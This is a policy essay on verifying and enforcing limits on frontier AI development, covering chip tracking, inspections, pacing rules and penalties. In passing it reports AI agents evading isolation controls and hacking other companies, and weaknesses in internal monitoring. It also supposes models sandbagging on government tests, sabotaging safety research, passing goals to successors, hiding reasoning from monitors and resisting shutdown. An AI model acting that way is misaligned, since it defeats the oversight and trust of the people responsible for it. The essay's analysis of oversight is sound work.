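### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

Audits work only at sites that auditors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement and found that most focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. The analysis suggests that enforcement would fail first at hidden sites.

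New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. If they did this reliably, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

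That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific buildings. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a government with intelligence agencies and access to sales records could do better. Still, between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner. Half a million would fill 50 sites with 10,000 chips each.

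Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in two months, close to outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. One such site could not match today's frontier developers, but it could train a more capable model than GPT-4 because algorithms have improved since then. As algorithms keep improving, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have to find ever smaller data centres.

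Monitoring a data centre's electricity use is a weak substitute for seeing the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. States might also try to hide data centres under water, but whether such sites could be large enough to train frontier models is an open question, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

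Because rogue data centres are hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. Delay makes tracking harder, since inspectors may later have to look for every chip sold without a record. A government could start a chip registry long before deciding whether to slow AI developers down.

### Proofs that keep secrets

Hardware and cryptography could let an inspector check a data centre without reading the company's data. In the design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. Checking would then work in four steps:

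1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through, a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the company stores the data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust.
4. The facility reruns the work the company declared and checks that it produces the same output.

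The inspector needs to check very few records. If a company falsifies one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however many records there are. If it falsifies only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27%.

The design also tries to stop either side from cheating with the device. Optical splitters let the company see everything that goes to the inspector, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaking. The device rewrites parts of each message and changes its timing to remove places where the company could hide information.

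This would make it difficult for a company to get the results of a secret job out of the building, provided inspectors also watched for other connections, but it would not directly stop the company from running the job. Rerunning the work exactly is still a problem, because AI computations can give slightly different results each time. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Making one that a hostile government could not defeat would presumably take much longer.

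Other designs limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that the chips can serve customers but not carry out large training runs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for both this method and inspectors, and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify.

Switching chips off is the most reliable way to verify a slowdown, but also the most expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it makes restraint much more costly because it ends the economic benefits of running existing models. Better verification technology is therefore valuable even if inspectors could do their job without it, because it would let developers keep serving customers during a slowdown.

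### Are human inspectors enough?

Many sceptics of an international slowdown say it must wait for technology like this. They argue that the United States and China would refuse any monitoring that leaked their secrets, and that the tools that protect secrets cannot yet withstand a determined state, which could extract a chip's security keys or fake its workload.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could read messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, question employees and visit data centres. To enforce a ban on AI agents doing AI research by themselves, they could start with the jobs using the most computing power and check what each was for. According to the article, most companies already keep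 the necessary logs, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them.

This is convincing for large training runs at known companies. Such a run uses many thousands of chips for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from someone who could see the job records and talk to the engineers. METR's work at Anthropic also shows that a few outsiders can learn a great deal from internal data in under three months.

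Subtler limits would be harder to enforce, because companies do not always know what their own AI is doing. OpenAI's controls did not keep 1,200 supposedly isolated agents from working together in July. In October METR reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks of testing. Inspectors who relied on the same monitoring would miss whatever it missed. AI can help them search the records, but the investigators of the July attack could not fully trust the AI's analysis.

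AI Frontiers argues that inspection would do little to reduce secrecy, since employees already move between companies, publish their research and share discoveries widely at work, and states can steal most of the rest. This is partly true today, but will become less true as companies improve their security. Inspection is also a quicker and more reliable way to learn secrets than theft. The United States would lose more than China because it has more to reveal, and China could use what it learned as soon as the slowdown ended.

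An inspector who has to decide whether a piece of AI research is permitted must understand it, and so learns the developer's secrets. The article compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads, but those inspectors didn't need to learn how the warheads worked. The START treaty even let the host country cover the warheads during the count.

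Hidden sites are a problem for both approaches. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and using satellites and electricity data as a further precaution. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that such tracking could work for new chips, but their figures show it would start with a large gap. Cryptographic devices would not close that gap, because the operator of a secret data centre would not install them.

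Better technology could keep secrets from leaking, but finding hidden sites depends mostly on records, intelligence and whistleblowers, which governments can start using now. Human inspectors could probably verify a short slowdown by the leading companies today if both governments accepted the loss of secrecy. A slowdown lasting many years would need stronger checks, because hidden chips would become more useful as algorithms improved. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it may also be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat.

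The case for starting with human inspectors is stronger within one country. An American inspector at an American company does not work for a rival state, and the government can punish anyone who leaks what they learn.

### Who bears the cost of checking?

A developer loses about as much from inspection whether it keeps to a limit or breaks it, so the loss does not change which choice is better once inspectors have arrived, but it does affect whether the developer will let them in. In the two-developer game, an agreement that inspection makes workable raises each side's payoff from 4 to 8, so a developer should accept it if lost secrets and other burdens take away less than 4 points. The leader has the most secrets to lose, so it is the most likely to refuse, and the others have little reason to slow down if the leader does not.

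Governments can reduce these losses. They can require inspectors to work on secure computers at the company's premises, bar them from joining a competitor for some years, and make leaking a crime. Internationally, inspectors could work for a neutral body, as nuclear inspectors do, and tell the other country only whether the company had complied. Evaluators also need good security. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

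Customers have a separate interest in privacy. METR's evaluators don't see customer data at Anthropic, and an auditor can often confirm that a customer is real without reading its messages. But under Cankaya and colleagues' design, a company would have to store everything customers sent and received for as long as the agreement required. A hospital or law firm might object even if no inspector opened the files. Governments could shorten the storage period by having inspectors choose their samples every day instead of months later.

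Money is a minor cost by comparison. If an experienced evaluator costs $1 million a year including support, a generous guess, six would cost what Anthropic takes in as revenue in 47 minutes, and a hundred would cost about 13 hours' revenue. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Donations can support a few teams, but a permanent system needs steadier funding. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay the evaluators itself, as the United States does with national banks, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was checking. People with the right skills are scarcer than money, and the companies also want to hire them.

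False alarms could do more damage. Suppose 200 large computing sites include two that are secretly training a prohibited model. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about two violators and ten compliant sites, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. If a country treated each alarm as proof and resumed racing, the agreement would soon collapse.

Suppose that in the game a false alarm ends an honest slowdown after a quarter of the period, so each side gets 5 points instead of 8. A 20% chance of this raises the confidence threshold from 29% to 34%, and a 50% chance raises it to 50%. Governments can avoid much of this harm by agreeing in advance that an alarm leads to an inspection within days and that the slowdown continues in the meantime. The inspection can use a more intrusive method than the original test because it affects only a few sites,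 but it has to be quick because a real cheat would gain from every extra day.

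## Which limits slow the frontier at the least cost?

A limit's cost depends largely on its design. A limit that doesn't reduce sales could raise the payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 2. In the stag hunt, that lowers how confident a company must be that others will slow, from 67% to 50%, before slowing is worthwhile. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a cheaper limit gives companies less reason to fight a law that binds them all.

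Any limit that works delays the next model, and the developer loses what that model would have earned during the delay. The earlier estimate of this loss for Anthropic was $1.6 billion for a six-week delay. Limits differ in what else the developer loses, such as current sales, the use of its chips, its trade secrets, or customers who move to companies the limit doesn't cover. They also differ in whether they slow development now or later, when the models are more dangerous.

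### More customers, less research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four limits the US government could impose on American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which developers could use their chips only for external inference and would have to leave the rest idle. Frontier training would stop, but companies could keep selling their existing models. No American rival could win customers with a better model, though a foreign one might.

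Besides stockpiling training data beforehand, a company could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so the same chips would do more when training resumed. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce a more precise limit.

Its next proposal would let some capability research continue. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Suppose a company has a million chips and now uses half for customers and half for capability research. Under the rule, it could use 700,000 for customers, 40% more than before, 250,000 for safety research, and 50,000 for capability research, a tenth of what it uses now.

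Whether revenue rises depends on demand. A company that is turning customers away could sell the extra capacity easily, while one with few customers would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle. A research start-up with no product could not comply, so the rule would need to exempt small companies.

The group modelled the rule starting once AI had fully automated programming. It assumed that the published safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. In the example above, effective research capacity would then fall to a fifth of its former level. If progress were proportional to the square root of that capacity, an illustrative assumption, it would continue at 45% of its former speed. The group expects most of the extra time to come while models are still relatively weak, when it thinks time is less valuable.

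The government could measure how fast models were improving and adjust the percentages accordingly. A developer might then train its models to do badly on the government's tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this, for instance by giving a model some extra training on the tested tasks to see how well it can do them.

### Why publish the safety research?

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. If a rule simply required "safety research", companies could label capability research as safety research, and auditors would struggle to prove them wrong.

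Requiring a company to publish its results removes the incentive to do research for an advantage over its rivals. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give the company a $50 million advantage if it kept the results secret. If it has to publish them, its rivals can use them too, so it spends $10 million and gains no advantage. An auditor then only has to check that the company published everything, and doesn't have to decide what the research was for.

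But researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's real models if they have to publish the code, and safety research on other models may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25% once the rules were producing safety research without much capability progress. With approval, companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

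Publication also doesn't give companies a reason to do good safety research. A company could meet its quota with uninformative experiments that are easy to design. The proposal partly addresses this by letting developers donate the computing power to safety non-profits, which would have more reason to use it well. Chinese developers could also read the published results, so any improvements in capability would help Chinese companies as much as American ones.

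### Keeping new models out of AI research

The group's third proposal would let developers use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell their newest models immediately, so the rule would not reduce current sales. The public would get to know each model before developers used it to help build its successors. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage safety research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

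Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of this. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

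The table shows the estimated effects of different waits, including the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. As in the earlier calculation, the estimates assume that a company trains four models a year and that each makes research 1.19 times as fast. The last column shows how many generations of AI could occur in a year if each built its successor instantly after its wait.

| Wait | Research speed compared with no wait | Time lost per year | Most generations per year |
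|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 98% | 9 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 90% | 38 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 84% | 57 days | 4 |
| 9 months | 59% | 148 days | 1.3 |

The slowdown from waiting grows as AI becomes more useful in research. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would halve that speed and a nine-month wait would cut it to an eighth. The effect of a fixed limit on research computing power does not grow automatically in this way. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, too, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at first and slower progress later than the 70% and 25% minimums do. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast can also accept the rule more easily, because if they are right it will slow progress only slightly.

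Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI calls Amodei's proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The table partly supports his view. Four to six generations a year is roughly as fast as developers release major models now, and each generation could be a much bigger improvement than a new one is today. But the wait would prevent a runaway process in which AI produced a new generation every week. The agency could also make the limit much stricter without a new law by using its power to extend the wait.

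A developer could try to avoid Amodei's wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". Frequent releases are feasible: Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The law could prevent this evasion by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

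Both rules would also have to cover research that developers buy from outside companies, which could do it with the newest models.

### Limiting the danger directly

The group's fourth proposal is to limit risk directly, since a slower pace is only a means of reducing it. Several independent assessors, with almost as much access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

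This limit could burden a careful company the least. The company could keep improving its models as long as it showed that doing so was safe, and it would have a reason to use safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. If it caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, it could withdraw that model and fix the problem without halting its other work.

The 1% figure comes from the group's 18-month example described earlier, in which careful pacing cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. It assumes three frontier companies. If each runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total is

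1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

That matches the group's figure, but only if pacing doesn't lengthen the period. The group hopes that pacing in the United States can add about a year. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and it would have to fall to 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter the longer the slowdown lasts. Otherwise, the risk added by the extra months offsets much of the safety the slowdown was meant to provide.

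Even 1% is a very high limit, as the group acknowledges. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse.

Estimates of the risk could also be badly wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the closest existing model for such assessments, didn't put a number on the risk. If assessors' estimates were too high or too low by a factor of three, companies they rated at 1% a month would really carry between 0.3% and 3%. The total over 18 months would be anywhere from 15% to 81%, and 81% is higher than the 75% for racing.

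A company would also have a strong incentive to pressure the assessors, and a government could use their judgement to punish a company it disliked. The group points out that corruption would be easier to detect under a computing rule, because whether a company used 70% of its chips for customers is a matter of fact.

### Thresholds tied to safety

Amodei proposes letting the authorities stop a developer from training or using a model that reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security measures to match. This limit does not require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Its cost depends on when the authorities intervene, because blocking a finished model could waste everything the company spent on training it. Developers would therefore benefit from clear standards before they start training.

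OpenAI proposed something similar on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor what models are doing. They argue that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

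OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a single number that measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the limits in law.

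Both plans work only if developers can show that a powerful model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to do this convincingly, even in theory. Westover works at the AI Futures Project, which had called limits based on risk assessments its best guess at the ideal system, but said they would need preparation. He expects that auditors would make confused and controversial judgements under great pressure to let companies continue, and that dangerous development would go ahead with "a stamp of approval".

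Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a related worry about the risk assessments that Amodei wants developers to write. He doesn't see how a law could specify them in a way that keeps an unwilling company from gaming them. He says Anthropic itself has written one safety document for California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

These are strong reasons not to depend on safety thresholds alone in the next year or two, but weaker reasons to leave thresholds out of a law. A threshold can stop a model that has an obvious problem, such as hiding its reasoning from monitors, even if nobody can prove that the models that pass are safe.

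### Caps and taxes on research

On Substack, felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes limiting research through three measures:

- A cap on the computing power each company can use for research and development in a year.
- A tax on research computing below the cap, with a rate that rises as a company uses more. Small companies would pay nothing.
- A limit on the size of any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous model.

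Limiting only training runs would leave most research unrestricted. Final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that goes into research and development, though that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Such a limit is still a useful backup, because a huge training run is harder to disguise as work for customers than many small experiments are.

The government can be more certain of how much research companies do under a cap, and of what the limit costs them under a tax. felipecalerof therefore favours caps for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as AI escaping human control, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. Under a tax, companies can continue the most valuable research and drop the rest. The tax slows research less as AI becomes more profitable, unless the government raises the rate.

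The same cap for every company would reduce the leaders' advantage. Suppose the leader uses 500,000 chips for research and a follower uses 100,000. A cap of 50,000 each would make them equal, while requiring both to cut their research chips by nine-tenths would leave them with 50,000 and 10,000. Followers might welcome the cap, but the leader would have more reason to oppose it, and more companies would reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. A company might also split into several firms to get more than one allowance, so the government would have to count related firms together.

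A separate tax would apply to the use of AI models and rise with their capability. It is meant to slow job losses if the most capable models replace workers instead of helping them. It would slow the frontier only indirectly, by leaving companies with less money for research. At the third-quarter rate of sales, a 10% tax on all of Anthropic's sales would cost it about $130 million a week if it could not pass any of that on to customers. If the tax were too high, customers would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

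### Why not simply pause?

felipecalerof's main objection to a short pause is that it may gain time when time is least useful. Safety research is most productive in what the essay calls a "critical window", when models are close enough to the dangerous level for researchers to study the danger but not yet there. A pause that ends before the window opens does not make the window any longer.

Suppose capabilities rise by 10 points a month and the critical window runs from 60 to 80 points, so researchers have two months in the window. A six-month pause at 30 points delays the window by six months, but researchers still get only two months in it. If chips and algorithms accumulate during the pause and progress then speeds up to 15 points a month, researchers get only 40 days. Halving the speed of progress inside the window would give them four months and delay later progress by only two months.

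This argument assumes someone can tell where the window is. felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if dangerous capabilities might appear without warning, or if preparing for them takes so long that a slowdown would not be enough. A long slowdown may also leave a smaller surplus of chips, because weaker demand would slow hardware improvements.

Pausing early can also give developers time for work other than research on dangerous models. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Better security is useful whatever a model can do, and companies can work on it before the critical window. Westover compares waiting to driving towards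 a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expected.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once developers would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner, but all favour moderate limits now to gain experience. That seems the most sensible response to the uncertainty, because a moderate limit does little harm if the danger is still years away, and a government can tighten an existing limit faster than it can pass a new law.

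### How the limits compare

| Limit | Cost to the company beyond a later model | Time gained | When it slows development most | Ease of checking | Effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with all computing power on customers | Idle chips if demand is weak | The length of the pause, less any rebound | As soon as it starts | Fairly easy | Severe for firms without customers |
| 70% customers, 25% published safety research | Some secrets, lower prices if demand is weak | Large | Early | Fairly easy | Severe for firms without customers |
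| Only models at least nine months old in AI research | Very little | About five months a year now, more later | Late | Moderate | Small |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Very little | One to two months a year now, more later | Late | Moderate | Small |
| 1% monthly risk limit | Assessments and safer methods | Unpredictable | Late | Very hard | High cost of assessment |
| Capability thresholds | Wasted training if a model is blocked | Depends on the thresholds | Late | Hard | None below the thresholds |
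| Cap and tax on research computing | Tax payments, and the leader's advantage | Large if the cap is low | Whenever the government tightens it | Moderate | None below the tax threshold |
| Tax on using capable models | A share of current revenue | Little | When capable models spread | Moderate | Helps firms that sell weaker models |

A nine-month age limit seems to gain the most time for the least money. Developers can keep selling every model, and the limit tightens by itself as AI takes over more of the research. Its main weakness is that auditors must judge what counts as research. A rule on how companies divide their computing power is easier to enforce and would slow them more today, so it is the better choice if the government must act before auditors can make those judgements.

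The AI Futures Project recommends choosing only one of these two, though it would combine an age limit with a minimum for published safety research. Congress could also start with Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, which at least one leading developer already supports, and let an agency lengthen it to nine months if models improved too quickly.

### Objections from industry

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do favour large companies. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate, while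 a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half of it on them.

Amodei's principles are for companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News. They would not cover a business that adapts an existing model to process invoices, as long as the law defined the frontier clearly. The FRONTIER Act could also protect small firms, because the audits and assessments it requires would depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Exempting every small model would be risky, because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

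Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The objection is serious for the risk limit and the capability thresholds, which depend on officials' judgement of what is safe. It applies much less to a fixed waiting period or a fixed share of computing power, though officials would still decide when to extend the wait or change the share.

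### Objections from people who want a ban

Some politicians think pacing leaves too much danger. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, responded to Amodei's first essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The cost of such a ban would depend on how it defined self-improving AI. Amodei says today's AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement, so banning only AI that does so would cost developers almost nothing now, while banning all use of AI in AI research would cost them a great deal, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

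A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams. A summary of the bill quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already exceed most people at many tasks, so a court could read this as covering products that companies sell today. A narrower definition would spare those products, but a permanent ban would still eventually forgo whatever superintelligence could do for medicine and the economy. Supporters would reply that giving up those benefits is worth it if nobody can build superintelligence safely, and none of the limits above can guarantee that anybody will build it safely.

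Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. According to Common Dreams, the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make legislation based on his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this promise by drafting a strong bill that follows the essay and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

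## What penalties would keep developers to a common limit?

A developer will keep to a legal limit if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the limit. Its expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the government catches and punishes it. For example, a 50% chance of paying a $10 billion fine is an expected loss of $5 billion.

### How large the penalty must be

In the two-developer game, the expected penalty is subtracted from the payoff for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns a developer 2 points more than slowing if its rival slows, and 4 points more if its rival races. An expected penalty above 2 points therefore makes slowing the better choice if the rival slows, and a penalty above 4 points makes slowing better whatever the rival does.

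If the expected penalty for breaking the limit is between 2 and 4, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by keeping to the limit if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required is 75% with a penalty of 2.5, 50% with a penalty of 3, and 25% with a penalty of 3.5. These thresholds are lower than the 80% in the first section because a law can punish both developers if they break the limit together, whereas the penalty in that section fell only on a developer that raced alone.

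The less likely the government is to catch a cheat, the larger the sanction has to be.

| Chance of punishment | Sanction needed if the rival slows | Sanction needed whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 2 | more than 4 |
| 50% | more than 4 | more than 8 |
| 25% | more than 8 | more than 16 |
| 10% | more than 20 | more than 40 |

A sanction of 40 points is ten times what each developer gets when both race, and a company may not have that much to lose. Heavy penalties can make up for mediocre inspection, but not for inspection that nearly always fails.

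By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $1.6 billion in revenue, or $5.0 billion if some customers left for a year. A company could avoid a loss of that size by secretly ignoring a six-week limit. If it had a 50% chance of escaping punishment, a fine would have to exceed roughly $3.2 billion to deter it, or $10 billion if obeying the limit would also lose it customers.

### Fines in force

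California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier AI, but none limits the pace of development. Their maximum penalties still show how large a fine legislators have been willing to set.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the California Business and Professions Code (2026), a large developer can be fined for failing to publish required documents, making certain false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

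New York made a similar cut to the penalties in its RAISE Act. The maximum fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act is much tougher. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

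The table compares what Anthropic would pay if each law punished a six-week breach of a pacing limit as severely as it punishes other violations. It also includes two bills in Congress.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Six-week breach by Anthropic | Share of the $1.6 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.06% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million to $3 million | 0.06% to 0.2% |
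| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | about $1.5 billion | 94% |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | none, but at least $1 million a day | $42 million or more | 3% or more |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | $84 million or $840 million | 5% or 53% |

Only the European fine comes close to the gain. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter equals its revenue in the third, which would make its 2026 turnover about $50 billion. The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so the maximum is always out of date for a company growing this fast. If the chance of punishment were one in two, the expected fine would be less than half the gain.

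Enforcement has barely begun. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, but OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, though California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every customer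 a company misled.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than the fines. But taking away profits deters a company only if it is certain to be caught, because a company that is caught only half the time still profits on average.

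The case has also moved more slowly than AI development. OpenAI's agents attacked in July, Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, and his office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Nearly four months passed before he sued, and a judgment could take years. A developer could gain and use a decisive lead before it paid anything.

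The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests come before formal proceedings. In October, Euronews reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any AI developer under the Act yet.

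### Blocking models and withdrawing resources

A regulator can also punish a developer by making it wait. Suppose a company starts a training run six weeks too early. If the regulator then blocks the finished model for six weeks, the company only loses its head start. If the company had a 50% chance of being caught, the block would have to last more than 12 weeks to deter it. Unlike a fixed fine, a block costs the company more as AI becomes more valuable.

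The European Commission can already restrict access to a model in the EU. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act say the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*). But a developer can still use a restricted model in its own research unless the order prohibits that too. For a company close to recursive self-improvement, internal use could be worth more than sales.

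Taking away computing power would punish a developer and slow its next model. But Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which are also its competitors. A supplier that could decide when to cut off a rival would have a reason to find violations, so a regulator should make that decision.

### Shutdown orders

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict access to a model or shut it down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose computing power cost more than $100 million. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

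The bill would do little to enforce a limit on pace. The secretary could give an order only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least $100 million in damage, so a secret training run that caused no incident would not qualify. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass it, but OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered that attack because it began in a cybersecurity test.

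The bill's fines for defying an order are also modest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so it could defy an order, pay the maximum fine of $20 million a day and keep most of its revenue. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, so a court could still force the company to comply. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then.

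A separate U.S. Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI until they had given the government detailed information about it. Its penalty clause sets a fine of at least $1 million a day and no maximum.

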